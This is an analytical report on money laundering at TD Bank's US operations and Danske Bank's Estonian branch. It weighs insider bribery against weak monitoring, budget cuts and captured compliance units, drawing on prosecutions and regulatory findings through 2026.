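A team at TD advised the bank to investigate insiders before any of the three men took a known bribe. In April 2019, the team, which was new to the bank's US anti-money-laundering department, studied 74 accounts that were sending money to Colombia. It recognised the method from FinCEN's warning, identified the branches where it was most common, and noticed that some accounts shared both an opening date and an address. It advised the bank to train staff at those branches, search for similar accounts, reconsider its rules on account opening and on cash deposits by third parties, and investigate "inside jobs/involvements".

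The advice reached the officer in charge of US compliance in July, who would later fail to read the reports on Sze's cheques carefully. Senior executives saw a similar presentation in September. That month, several mid-level executives acknowledged that the launderers were coming to TD because other banks had tightened their safeguards. They agreed that only a change in the branches' rules would stop it.

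Over the next eighteen months TD adopted none of the recommendations. Compliance staff discussed new rules with the managers who ran the branches, but the bank dropped them because they might spoil the "customer experience" and would require more staff. In July 2020 compliance staff also tried to set up monitoring for business accounts with many debit cards, but did not succeed. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021, though not all of that was necessarily laundering.

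These reasons explain why the rules on accounts and cards did not change, but not why TD failed to investigate its own staff, which would not have inconvenienced customers. The Justice Department gives no separate reason for that failure. The compliance department was short of money then, so perhaps nobody had time to investigate, or perhaps the suggestion was overlooked among three others that needed the branches' consent.

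An investigation in 2019 would not have caught the three men, because Nunez-Flores joined the bank in October 2020, Ayala joined in February 2023, and Gerardo Aquino, who had been there since 2012, seems to have started taking bribes in 2022. Following the neglected advice on account opening and monitoring accounts with many cards would each have hindered them more. But the team's list of busy branches included two where insiders "eventually worked", so launderers were using those branches before these insiders arrived. The launderers may have chosen them for their weak checks and later recruited whoever worked there. Earlier employees may also have been helping them, which an investigation could have found out.

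### One arrest exposes the others

TD did not discover any of the five on its own. Federal agents arrested Nunez-Flores in October 2023, and the IRS's *Bank insider charged with accepting bribes* (2023) announced the arrest on October 30. The announcement credits drug enforcement offices in Puerto Rico and Seattle as well as New Jersey, so drug investigations probably led agents to the bank.

TD helped investigators find similar conduct by other employees. On 8 November, nine days after the announcement, agents interviewed Gerardo Aquino at his home. He said he had opened an account for a customer's absent relative without being paid, because he was "nice and can't say no". Three weeks later he told them there had been one or two such cases. Ayala's employment at the bank also ended that month.

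TD found the insiders so quickly after an arrest that it probably had the evidence already. A New Jersey branch had opened numerous accounts for companies with Florida addresses. Dozens of foreign citizens shared an address in Miami. One account was opened while the branch was closed, and one insider arranged card pickups from his TD email address. TD's controls were designed to detect suspicious customers, and sometimes did, but these patterns only stand out when someone sorts the same records by employee. That would have been harder than it looks in hindsight, because TD had over ten million US customers and a search for unusual branch staff would also have flagged honest people, such as a banker who serves a large immigrant community.

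From 30 October, TD began to remove the five suspects from its payroll and change the controls they had got around. It strengthened its checks on opening accounts and issuing debit cards, and lowered cash withdrawal limits in certain countries, including Colombia.

The lower withdrawal limit is the easiest of these changes to evaluate. If the limit per card falls by half, a network needs twice as many cards to move the same sum, and a branch employee presumably cannot waive it. Its effect still depends on how many cards each account can have. Prosecutors describe the new card controls only as "enhanced" and do not specify whether software now refuses to issue a card above the limit. If it does, the two changes reinforce each other, but if the card limit is still a written rule, another bribed employee could offset the lower withdrawal limit by issuing more cards.

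### The prosecutions by December 2026

Nunez-Flores pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiring to launder money and to receiving bribes as a bank employee. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey said in *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme* that his sentencing was due on 27 May. The result does not seem to have been announced publicly.

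Ayala's case is the only one of the three with a known sentence. Agents arrested him in December 2024, and he pleaded guilty to the same two offences in January 2026. He had worked for the launderers for less than six months, from June to November 2023, and had boasted of being "tapped in with them Venezuelans". On 10 June a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison (IRS, *TD bank insider sentenced to prison for accepting bribes*, 2026) and three years of supervised release (FDIC OIG, *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes*). A month later Wilfredo Aquino, who had processed far more money over a longer period, received a prison sentence almost twice as long.

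Prosecutors first charged Gerardo Aquino in March 2024, but only with obstruction for lying to the agents about the bribes. He pleaded guilty on 6 October 2026 to the laundering conspiracy and to taking bribes. A judge is due to sentence him on 23 March 2027.

No announced case clearly matches either of the other two insiders, including the one who opened more than a hundred accounts from text messages. TD has had other corrupt employees whose conduct was connected to the same scheme. American Banker's *Former TD Bank employee pleads guilty to insider fraud* describes one, named Rodriguez, who admitted taking bribes. People in Colombia withdrew about $172,665 from accounts he had opened, but he received no bribes for those accounts.

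## How much of the laundering at TD Bank depended on bribery

Laundering networks moved at least $671 million in suspected criminal money through TD, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Employees who took bribes handled about a fifth of it: $39 million through accounts that the five insiders opened, and $92 million in official cheques that Wilfredo Aquino processed for Sze. If Sze's gift cards to employees helped him move all of his money, the share linked to bribery rises to about three quarters. Prosecutors have not alleged that bribery was involved in most of the rest.

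A bribed employee may handle money that would have got through anyway. A bribe made a difference only if an honest employee in the same job would have stopped the money, slowed it down or exposed the people behind it. It is often doubtful that an honest employee at TD would have done any of these, because the bank itself had weakened so many of its other controls.

### What the monitoring system left out

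From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's transaction monitoring system did not check 92 per cent of the bank's transactions by number and 74 per cent by value, or 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. It left out most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries most American wages and bills. Compliance staff proposed scenarios for monitoring clearing-house payments in 2012, but an executive rejected them, and further attempts in 2019 and 2020 failed. TD accepted these facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, and nobody has suggested that a launderer bribed anyone to make these decisions.

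The 92 per cent figure is less relevant to the known schemes than it looks, because most of those payments were presumably salaries and rent, whereas Sze brought in cash and the insiders' clients withdrew it from ATMs in Colombia. Two narrower decisions helped them more. In 2011 TD switched off its scenarios for large cash activity by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), in 2013 it also retired two scenarios for funnel accounts, which collect deposits in one place for withdrawal in another. This was also supposed to be temporary, but an employee later complained that one of them "sits there idle going on seven or eight years now".

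The Justice Department says TD added no scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN counts a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015, so the gap may have started slightly later than prosecutors say. TD has admitted the prosecutors' version but neither admits nor denies FinCEN's additional findings. From 2018 to 2022, the bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios, although the officer in charge of US compliance had assured an oversight committee that her staff did such testing on all of them.

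Limits on spending explain much of this. Executives expected each department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a rule they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 per cent. Two executives listed keeping costs flat among their achievements in their own performance reviews.

Software was only part of the cost of monitoring, because a person has to review every alert, and TD saved on reviewers by making its software check less. FinCEN found that TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. When staff wanted to update the monitoring system's list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives, so staff could remove countries but not add them. In 2023, TD tested a replacement system that covered more payments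 and estimated that it would need almost three times as many compliance staff.

### $123 million without an alleged bribe

Between March 2021 and March 2023, a group posing as wholesale dealers in diamonds, gold and jewellery moved about $123 million through the TD accounts of at least five shell companies. Prosecutors do not allege that the group bribed anyone. The group was not especially careful either, since the companies shared the same signatories and TD knew from the start that they were connected.

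The group deposited more than $122 million in cash into one main account, then quickly moved about $120 million of it to its other accounts at TD. The monitoring system produced no alerts on that account, though the Justice Department estimates that the retired cash scenario would have produced about 161 in 13 months. TD had scenarios for money that leaves an account soon after it arrives, but these did not cover transfers between TD accounts. The bank also rated the companies as high-risk, but it had no special scenarios for high-risk customers, so the rating led only to periodic reviews.

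Some branch employees noticed anyway and sent two unusual transaction referrals (UTRs), which described the cash as "excessive for their type of industry". FinCEN describes what is almost certainly the same group. It says the sales team was nervous about the cash but acknowledged that it was what made these customers so lucrative. TD signed them up for armoured-car collections and waived some of their fees. Some of the group's transactions did raise alerts, but analysts closed them if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", assuming that jewellers would naturally trade with one another. The group apparently didn't have to bribe an analyst to get those alerts closed.

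The group, which had no known insider, moved about $9 million a month before TD reported it. Sze's network, which bribed staff with gift cards for years and had around 100 branches to choose from, averaged about $12.5 million a month. The group without a known insider therefore moved money at nearly three quarters of the pace of Sze's network.

The jewellery case shows that a launderer could get more than $100 million in cash into TD without a known bribe, but Sze's riskier method may still have needed some goodwill from tellers. The jewellers needed less from the tellers because a precious-metals dealer has a better excuse for large amounts of cash than the clothing companies in Sze's network, and because Sze was not a signatory on the accounts he used. The jewellers may also have paid somebody whom investigators never found, since TD did not discover any of its five insiders until the police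 arrested one.

TD filed its first suspicious activity report (SAR) on the jewellers in April 2022, after law enforcement alerted the bank. Only about $3 million went through their accounts after that.

### Tellers who raised the alarm

The retired cash scenario would also have produced 271 alerts on the business accounts of Sze's network. Those alerts might not have stopped him, because TD already had plenty of warnings. In January 2020 a branch employee wrote in a UTR that a customer might belong to a group that was "possible laundering money". Another UTR, in May, identified two members of the network who were working together at several branches. TD's investigators filed a SAR afterwards, but according to FinCEN it did not clearly explain the connection.

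Managers knew as well. In August 2020 one branch manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Later that year a manager pleaded with several regional managers to act, because the activity was "getting out of hand" and his tellers no longer felt comfortable handling it. In February 2021 an employee saw that the network had used cash to buy more than $1 million in official cheques in one day and asked how that was not money laundering. A back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is".

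All this happened while Sze was handing out gift cards. If he meant them to keep staff quiet, they did not work on everyone. But staff reported far less than they saw, and nobody sent a UTR about the $372,000 transaction that the camera in midtown New York recorded. The gift cards may explain some of those omissions.

Another explanation applies after August 2020. The team that received UTRs was short of staff, processed them by hand and often fell behind. A senior manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending UTRs about a customer unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. The procedure broke the bank's policy, and it covered Sze's network. FinCEN says a manager told branches that they did not need to report the network for six months. Several employees took the instruction to mean that the bank was willing to accept the activity.

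Some staff kept reporting. One wrote in September, in capital letters, that the customer deposited a lot of cash every day, and another said in November that they did not feel comfortable accepting the deposits. But a missing UTR from August onwards is very weak evidence of bribery, because an honest teller who followed instructions would not have sent one either.

The cash reports that the compliance officer failed to read carefully also contained obvious warnings. The February 2020 report showed that two of the network's companies had bought $8.5 million in official cheques, $8.3 million of it with cash. They were the biggest buyers at two branches. Later reports highlighted a supposed clothing company that handled between $8 million and $20 million in cash each quarter, even during the pandemic. Nobody is alleged to have bribed the officer, but FinCEN found that her only comment was a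 request to receive the report quarterly instead of monthly.

More alerts would have added to the evidence the bank was already failing to use. They might have helped more in the jewellers' case, where TD had received only two UTRs. But analysts who closed alerts because of the word "jewels" could easily have closed 161 more.

### Accounts the bank had decided to close

Even after TD decided to close a customer's account, money often kept moving through it. For much of the period, one employee reviewed the thousands of requests to close retail accounts that came in each year. Bank policy allowed 35 days for this review, but closing an account in a complex case took more than five months on average. Between 2018 and 2021, customers moved another $5.16 billion through accounts after TD had decided to close them.

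Sze's network and MLO-2, one of the networks that withdrew money in Colombia, accounted for $168 million of this. The two networks moved about $513 million through TD in total, so around a third of their money may have passed through after the bank made its decision. The share could be nearer a sixth if the $168 million counts the same money both when it arrived and when it left.

By this stage, the earlier controls had worked well enough for TD to decide to drop the customer. A queue then delayed the customer's removal, but prosecutors do not allege that anyone took bribes to lengthen it. Launderers would have had little reason to bribe staff for a delay that was already happening.

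The delays did make other bribes more valuable. FinCEN describes a branch employee, probably Oscar Nunez-Flores, who took bribes to open accounts for shell companies and tried to lift freezes on some of them. Five of these accounts handled more than $20 million in transactions before TD closed them, on average eight months after they opened. If TD had closed them within a few weeks, the client would have had to pay for replacements much more often.

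### The case for bribery as a cause

The best evidence that bribery mattered in its own right is the cases where a control worked until an insider defeated it. Insiders got frozen cards unblocked and replaced accounts the bank had closed. More spending on software would have produced more freezes and closures, which the same insiders could have undone.

A larger compliance budget would not have put Sze's name on the currency transaction reports (CTRs) either. A bank sends every CTR to the government, whether or not its own analysts look into the transaction. If Wilfredo Aquino had named Sze in every required report, investigators outside TD would have had hundreds of chances to find him, however badly the bank was run. FinCEN says the false reports sent investigators after the wrong people.

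The launderers also kept paying bribes, which suggests that they valued the help, though the bribes were too small to show that they valued it highly. MPA's *TD insider plea deepens scrutiny of bank's US money-laundering failures* quotes Philip Lamparello, a senior lawyer in the US Attorney's Office in New Jersey, as saying that complex laundering schemes "often depend on insiders". He was commenting on an insider's guilty plea, so he naturally stressed the insider's part.

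### The case for bribery as a small addition

Others give more weight to the bank's own choices. Argentieri said in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks* that TD's inadequate programme had "allowed" its insiders to help launder money. Rusch argues in *TD Bank Pleads Guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and Money Laundering Conspiracy* that the leadership's budget strategy restricted compliance work and led to the laundering by all three networks. None of the eight findings in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) mentions bribery.

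The main criminal fine was not based on bribery either, and would presumably have been the same without it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024), the fine rested on a rarely used provision that lets a court fine a bank up to $500,000 for each day without an adequate programme. The parent company agreed to pay $1.43 billion, which is $500,000 for each of the 3,590 days from the start of 2014 to 30 October 2023, less a 20 per cent discount for cooperation and about $2 million for bonuses that TD took back.

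However, official statements and penalties are a poor guide to what caused the laundering. Regulators supervise banks, so they describe what the bank did wrong, and prosecutors charge corrupt employees separately. The withdrawals in Colombia are better evidence. In 2021, people made 675,570 withdrawals there from 12,227 TD accounts. The insiders' $39 million, spread over several years, equals about a quarter of the total withdrawn there in 2021. Their share of the laundering could be much higher, since some of the withdrawals may have been innocent. But withdrawals had been rising since 2018, before any of the three identified insiders is known to have taken a bribe.

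The timing of the gift cards may also suggest that some of the laundering didn't depend on bribery. FinCEN says Sze gave them out in 2020 and 2021, although his network started using TD in 2018. If those dates are right, the network laundered money there for about two years before the first known gift. But the Justice Department says he gave them out throughout the scheme, and neither agency has published a list of dates.

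### How the two explanations fit each scheme

The bank's own failures are enough to explain what happened in the jewellery case, so there is no reason to infer bribery unless evidence of a bribe turns up.

Sze probably could have got his cash into TD without the gift cards, since compliance staff and managers knew about him for at least a year and did not stop him. If Aquino had refused to serve him, Sze could have gone to another branch. Bribery probably did more to keep his name from the government, though that is uncertain too. Some branch employees later said they believed they did not have to name the person handling the cash if the account holder was also there. A teller who honestly believed this would have left out Sze's name without a bribe. That excuse is weaker for Aquino, given what he knew.

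Bribery mattered most in the Colombian scheme. But careless branches gave MLO-2 some of its cards without a bribe, so even without corrupt staff, the bank would still have had a serious problem with withdrawals in Colombia, though probably a smaller one. The launderers would also have found it harder to recover from each freeze or closure.

The two explanations also overlap, because employees who take bribes are less likely to be caught at a badly run bank. FinCEN found that TD's internal reports did not convey how serious employee involvement in suspicious activity was. The compliance officer also told staff to delete several recommendations from a draft briefing on funnel accounts, including one to "dig deeper for more individuals". Better monitoring and faster account closures would probably have prevented some of the bribery or ended it sooner, but removing the corrupt employees would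 not have switched on the cash scenarios or cleared the queue of closure requests. On balance, the bank's own choices explain more of the $671 million than bribery does.

It is impossible to say how much more, because nobody has published the dates on which Sze gave out the cards, the names of everyone who took them, or a comparison between branches with and without insiders. When FinCEN announced the penalty, it said it had ordered an independent review of which TD employees were involved in the failures or did not escalate them. That review could show how many of the people who let the money through had been bribed.

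## Relationship managers at Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Estonian prosecutors allege that staff who looked after foreign customers at Danske Bank's Estonian branch ran their own laundering business from 2007 to 2015 and hid it from the rest of the bank. Six former employees deny the charges, and no verdict seems to have been published by early December 2026. The alleged operation was more organised than the bribery at TD Bank, where insiders sold favours to launderers one account or one deposit at a time.

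The evidence varies greatly in strength. The *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which the bank commissioned from the law firm Bruun & Hjejle, describes the bank's systems in detail but does not identify individual customers or employees. Journalists later obtained police files, which contain emails, chats and interviews, but also suspicions that no court has tested. The 2023 charges name fewer people than those files do. Courts have so far ruled only on related matters, such as the guilt of one customer.

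### Ten thousand customers from abroad

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired the Estonian business in 2007 when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank. The business had served customers from abroad since the 1990s, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet countries. The bank called these customers its Non-Resident Portfolio, and a separate group of employees managed them. The portfolio had 3,000 to 4,000 customers at any time and about 10,000 in total between 2007 and 2015. Investigators also looked at other customers of the branch with some link abroad, which brought the number under investigation to about 15,000.

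About €200 billion flowed through these accounts, counting all money that entered the portfolio from outside and left it again, whether or not it was laundered. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but gave no amount, because a customer who made one suspicious payment may also have made ordinary ones. By September 2018 the investigators had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those who matched the most risk indicators, and considered the vast majority of them suspicious.

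The business suited the bank because it consisted mainly of payments, currency exchange and securities trading, which carried almost no credit risk. By the end of 2013 the portfolio held 44 per cent of all non-resident deposits in Estonian banks, up from 27 per cent in 2007. Danske Bank estimates its gross income from these customers at 1.5 billion Danish kroner, or roughly €200 million. That is a thin margin, about €1 for every €1,000 that passed through, but the branch needed little capital to earn it.

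### Manual checks on a separate computer system

The branch had its own IT platform. Danske planned to move its Baltic business onto the group's platform but dropped the plan in 2008 because of the cost and work involved. The group's transaction monitoring therefore did not cover the branch, and head office in Copenhagen could see little of what the branch's customers were doing. Many of the customer files were in Estonian or Russian.

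Employees at the branch screened customers and payments mainly by hand. In early 2014, Danske's internal auditors and an outside consultancy found that this screening was inadequate. The branch knew too little about who owned its customers and where their money came from, and it did not respond properly to suspicious customers.

Over the years, the branch filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) on 653 customers in the portfolio. Even if only 5,000 of the 6,200 customers examined later were suspicious, the branch had reported at most 13 per cent of them. The later investigators had hindsight, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

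### What the bankers allegedly sold

A relationship manager is a customer's main contact at the bank and is supposed to know the customer's business. The Baltic Times' *Former employees of Danske Bank's Estonian branch plead not guilty* (2023) reports charges that the accused sold customers companies that hid their real owners. They also allegedly prepared documents for a fee, advised customers on hiding the electronic trail of a transfer, and arranged transfers whose only purpose was to obscure where the money came from.

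*‘The Contract Factory’* (2022), by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, draws on a leaked 160-page report that Estonian investigators presented to 19 bankers in late 2021. The investigators believed that Erik Lidmets and Juri Kidjajev, who headed the unit one after the other, had begun selling such services in 2005, before Danske owned the business. Data from Lidmets's computer indicated that the group had created more than 1,122 offshore companies between 2006 and 2010.

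A customer with money to hide could apparently get everything he needed from the same banker. First he bought a company, for instance a British partnership owned by two companies in Belize, which made the real owner almost impossible to identify. If the paperwork needed a director, the banker could provide a stand-in, at a price of €1,000 according to one chat from 2014. The banker then helped him prepare the documents for the bank's checks. If a later payment needed an explanation, the banker could supply a contract. In September 2014 Mihhail Murnikov, one of the accused, allegedly offered to make contracts with stamps and signatures for €1,500 per company.

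In another chat, Murnikov allegedly discussed a company's supposed owner whom nobody had ever seen, and told a colleague that about half the people in the bank's database were like him. Murnikov may have been exaggerating, but the auditors had also found that the branch did not know who owned many of its customers.

According to seized documents, a tenth of the fee typically went to a company the bankers used as cover, Kidjajev and Lidmets each took about €50 to €150, and the banker who made the sale kept the rest. In some cases the bankers instead charged a percentage of the money passing through.

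Beta Consult, one of the companies that collected fees, was registered in the Marshall Islands and had an account at the Estonian branch. Its owner on paper, a Ukrainian man, told reporters he had never heard of it. According to OCCRP's *Rinse, Profit, Repeat* (2020), which is based on leaked police files, Kidjajev received monthly reports of Beta's revenue. Each banker had a personal code to put on its invoices so the group could see who had sold what.

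Beta took in more than $150,000 in September 2012. Divided equally among the 11 bankers OCCRP describes, that would be about $13,600 each, at a time when a relationship manager's take-home pay was probably around €2,000 a month. This is revenue for a single month, and some of it must have gone toward setting up companies. Even so, a banker who received only a third of that $13,600 would have earned more from Beta than from the bank.

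The codes suggest organised sales, which are much harder to explain as carelessness than a missing document is. The invoices are less reliable evidence of who made each sale. Several named a woman who had once designed Beta's logo for €64 and said she had never sold a company for anyone.

### Loans to a company linked to Erik Lidmets

A customer can also reward a banker by lending money to a company connected with him and never asking for it back. The payment then looks like an ordinary loan in the bank's records. Estonian police suspected that Lidmets benefited this way.

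In 2008, while heading the unit, Lidmets approved the documents to open an account for Goldcraft Universal, a company with an address in Odessa. The bank's database named an elderly Serbian man as its owner. The man later told OCCRP that he knew nothing about the company and that somebody might have stolen his identity. Police found that he had not entered Estonia that year and that the Odessa address did not exist.

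Between March 2011 and September 2012, about $2 million stolen from a Georgian state investment fund passed through Goldcraft's account. Over the same period, Goldcraft sent $500,000, described as a loan, to the Estonian company Eridan DVL. OCCRP found no sign in Eridan's accounts that it ever repaid the money. Lidmets became a joint owner of Eridan in 2013, after an anonymous Panamanian company had owned it for years. The police suspected that Goldcraft's payments secretly rewarded him for opening the account and concealing its owner.

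The dates complicate this theory. Danske fired Lidmets in April 2010, after an internal audit found that someone had used his IP address to log in to accounts connected with the same Serbian man. Goldcraft's payments came about a year or more later, when he could no longer help it from inside the bank. A payment in 2011 is weaker evidence of a corrupt bargain in 2008 than one made at the time would have been, although a reward can arrive late, particularly between people who still do business together.

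Loans from another customer fit the theory better. A company called Korberg, which supposedly belonged to the same Serbian man, had lent Eridan more than €1.7 million by 2009, when Lidmets was still at the bank. Eridan used the money to buy and renovate two houses in Tallinn, and rented one cheaply to a gym owned by Lidmets's wife. Korberg cancelled nearly €350,000 of the debt in 2010. Eridan reported that Korberg had cancelled another €1 million in 2011 and 2012, although Korberg had been dissolved by then.

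If Goldcraft's $500,000 was a bribe for handling the $2 million, the bribe rate was 25 per cent, about 2,000 times the rate Da Ying Sze paid in gift cards at TD. The real rate was probably much lower, because Goldcraft may have moved a lot of other money that the Georgian authorities had no reason to trace.

### The committee that accepted new customers

A banker could not accept a new foreign customer alone. A committee gave the final approval, and its members included the head of the branch, its head of compliance and Kidjajev. On paper, this was at least as strict as a four-eyes rule, which requires two people to approve an action.

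The committee relied on information that others had gathered. Murnikov told investigators that agents found clients in countries such as Russia and Azerbaijan and passed their details to Kidjajev and a colleague, who offered the clients to the relationship managers. Whoever took on a client then helped prepare the documents. If the allegations are true, the people who stood to profit from a client had often put together the client's file, and one of them also had a vote on it.

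The other members may have approved customers because the documents were convincing, or because they did not look closely. The prosecutors' claim that the bankers hid their business from the rest of the bank supports the first explanation. Bruun & Hjejle's conclusion that every control function, including compliance, had failed is consistent with the second. Either way, the additional approvers offered little protection, because they had no independent source of information about the customer.

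### The charges and the defence

The Baltic Times' *6 people indicted for money laundering in Estonian branch of Danske Bank* (2023) reported that prosecutors charged Kidjajev, Lidmets, Murnikov, Jevgeni Agnevštšikov, Marko Teder and Natalja Komarova on 17 April 2023. The charges cover about $1.6 billion and a further €6 million. Prosecutors also seized property worth €10 million. According to eesti.ca, they said the six had earned it from laundering.

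That property is worth slightly less than 1 per cent of the sum in the charges, which is a little higher than the highest bribe rate among TD's insiders. It is only a rough guide to what the bankers earned, because the seizure is meant to secure a possible confiscation, and the accused could have spent some of their income or earned part of their wealth legally.

The charges concern less than 1 per cent of the €200 billion that flowed through the branch. One reason is that prosecutors must prove that the money came from a crime, and they included eight such crimes, committed in Russia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Switzerland, the United States and Iran. Most of the money in the investigators' report, at least $1.4 billion, came from one scheme, the Azerbaijani Laundromat. The rest of the €200 billion may include a lot of laundered money that nobody can trace to a particular crime, but the charges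 are not evidence of it.

The number of suspects has also fallen. Bruun & Hjejle found that 42 employees and agents had been involved in some suspicious activity, and the bank reported eight former employees to the police. Investigators later accused 19 bankers, but concluded that two were not involved, while another two gave evidence. They expected 15 to face charges, but prosecutors eventually charged six.

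The trial opened in Harju County Court on 13 November 2023, and all six defendants pleaded not guilty. At the second hearing the defence challenged documents that set out the bank's internal rules. Some had blank signature spaces, so the defence argued that somebody might have written them afterwards. The prosecutor, Maria Entsik, replied that the files contained digital signatures. Postimees' *Examination of evidence starts at Danske trial* reports that the defence also objected to written explanations from former employees, whom it had tried and failed to call as witnesses. Unlike court witnesses, these employees had not given their accounts under oath or faced questions from the defence. This objection matters most for what the bank's rules were and who was responsible for what, and would not by itself discredit the chats and invoices.

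Agnevštšikov told investigators in January 2019 that the bank had overloaded its relationship managers and given them poor technical systems. He said he had 350 to 400 clients at times, when about 100 was normal. His figures are plausible, since 3,000 to 4,000 customers divided among 11 bankers comes to about 270 to 360 each. In the Star's *Banker in Danske's money laundering case speaks out* (2019), Murnikov also describes spending his days handling as many transactions as he could. The bank's own investigation confirms that the systems were poor.

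Overload could explain why a banker missed a false address or never asked who owned a company, but it is a poor answer to the accusation that he sold the customer that company. To answer that, the defence would have to show that the messages are unreliable or that the bankers did not know the money was criminal. Setting up an offshore company is not in itself laundering, and a banker could take an improper commission on it without knowing what the customer planned to do. But Graham Barrow, an anti-money-laundering specialist, told OCCRP that bankers who sell such companies to their own clients are in effect colluding to launder money, because they can no longer check those clients independently. He describes a serious conflict of interest, but the six are charged with intentionally concealing the owners, and prosecutors have to prove that for each of them.

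After Agnevštšikov left the bank in 2015, he deposited €143,850 in cash in his accounts. He said the money was a loan from a Ukrainian man. OCCRP found that a man with the same name as the Ukrainian owned three companies that had been Agnevštšikov's clients at the bank. Agnevštšikov denies any guilt, according to his lawyer.

### How the business came to light

In 2007, soon after the purchase, Estonia's financial supervisor published a critical inspection report, and the Russian central bank warned of possible tax evasion and money laundering worth billions of roubles a month. Danske's head office did not act on either warning, partly because it believed for years that the branch had suitable controls for such risky customers.

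That belief lasted until early 2014, when a whistleblower's report and new findings from the group's internal auditors showed how weak the controls were. Even then, the bank took almost two years to close the business. The Estonian supervisor sanctioned the bank in July 2015, the foreign-customer division closed at the end of that year, and the last accounts closed in early 2016. In 2017, the Danish newspaper Berlingske and OCCRP revealed that billions in suspicious money had gone through the branch. In December 2018, the Estonian police detained ten former employees.

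Audits produced results twice, in 2010 and 2014. In 2010 the auditors had evidence against one man, and the bank removed him. Kidjajev succeeded him, and if the charges are right, the business continued for another five years. Dismissing an insider works much better when he has acted alone than when his successor is his partner. The 2014 audit examined how the branch dealt with its foreign customers in general, and eventually led to the closure of the whole division.

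### What courts have decided

Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 and agreed to pay $2 billion. B.T.'s *Danske Bank-filial håndterede suspekte betalinger til Trump* (2026) puts its combined settlement with the American and Danish authorities at about 15 billion kroner. That is roughly ten times the gross income the bank had earned from the non-resident customers. The three-year probation imposed under the plea ended on 13 December 2025, according to bb.lv's *Free with a Clear Conscience* (2025). Two days later, Danske's chief executive, Carsten Egeriis, said that all formal processes with the US Justice Department and regulators over the portfolio were complete, according to Bloomberg's *Danske Bank Says DoJ Probation Over Estonia Scandal Has Ended* (2025).

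The bank's guilty plea does not decide the case against the six, because the bank could admit its failures without establishing how much criminal collusion had taken place. In 2018, Danske's own investigators said they could not determine this with reasonable certainty.

Courts have not held the bank's leadership personally responsible either. Investors sued Thomas Borgen, the chief executive from 2013 to 2018, arguing that he was liable for the branch's irresponsible management and for their losses on Danske shares. Insurance Journal's *Former Danske Bank CEO Cleared in $322M Investor Lawsuit* (2022) reports that a Danish court cleared him in November 2022 and ordered the investors to pay his legal costs. He will also not face a criminal trial, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *No Danske executives to be prosecuted*.

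In the largest laundering case to reach judgment, a Danish court in June 2022 jailed a customer, a 49-year-old Lithuanian woman who had confessed. Between December 2008 and March 2016, nearly €4 billion passed through companies with accounts at the Estonian branch, according to The Local's *Danish court jails woman in 4 billion euro money laundering case* (2022). That is more than twice the amount in the charges against the bankers. The conviction shows that criminals used the branch for large-scale laundering, but not whether any banker knowingly helped them.

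### Capture of a unit

If the prosecutors are right, a unit at Danske was captured, meaning that the people who should have checked one another shared the income from not checking. A bribed employee at TD still had to worry about colleagues, some of whom reported what they saw. In a captured unit, a colleague who notices is likely to be a partner in the scheme, and the manager who would receive the complaint takes a cut of each sale, so an honest newcomer would have to go outside the unit to report anything.

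In Estonia the initiative also came from the bankers, who allegedly advertised their services, set prices and sometimes moved customers' money through companies they secretly controlled. The bankers were selling a service of their own, so "bribe" is not quite the right word for these fees. Only the suspected rewards to Lidmets resemble a bribe in the usual sense.

Investigators say some of the bankers took clients with them to other banks after 2015 and continued laundering, in some cases after police had questioned them in December 2018. This kind of arrangement is harder to break up than one with a bribed teller, because the bankers allegedly had companies, forged paperwork and a list of clients that they could use elsewhere, while a teller who loses her job usually loses whatever she had to sell.

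Two of the unit's 19 bankers turned out not to have been involved, and prosecutors charged only six. But control of a unit depends more on who runs it than on how many of its members take part in corruption, and both managers who ran this one are on trial.

The bank's legitimate income may also have protected the unit. Even without a share of any private fees, managers elsewhere in Danske could see the benefit of a business that grew steadily and used little capital. Most of the bank's presentations about the branch included little or nothing about the non-resident customers, so few senior people had occasion to ask where that income came from.

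### Whether the case supports the claim about automation

Danske's branch is weak evidence for the claim that automation makes the remaining human decision-makers the point where controls can be corrupted. Investigators say the bankers' business began in 2005, and the branch was still screening customers and payments mainly by hand in 2014. Employees were doing nearly all the checks, so automation had not narrowed launderers' targets to a few people.

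If anything, the case suggests that manual controls can be easier to corrupt than automated ones. A TD employee could open an account or unfreeze a card but usually needed someone else for the rest, whereas an Estonian relationship manager could allegedly supply the company, its director, its paperwork and the reason for each payment.

The two banks shared one weakness that does not depend on automation. In both cases, a check ended with the bank trusting an employee who was allegedly working for the criminals. After software at TD froze cards, Gerardo Aquino got them unblocked by phoning a hotline and vouching for the withdrawals. In Estonia, compliance officers queried some of the money from a fraud against Facebook, and investigators say that one of the suspected bankers assured them the transfers were legitimate.

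A single branch with little automation cannot disprove the claim either, because the claim is about what happens when software takes over. The best test would have compared the branch before and after it joined the group's platform, but it never joined. The group's monitoring would probably have flagged accounts that received large sums and were quickly emptied. The bankers could have answered those alerts with forged contracts, and some reviewers would have believed them. But reviewers in Copenhagen would have had no share in the fees, and in time they might have noticed that the same few relationship managers kept explaining suspicious payments. Much of the benefit would have come from moving the review out of the branch, which a bank can do without automating the review.

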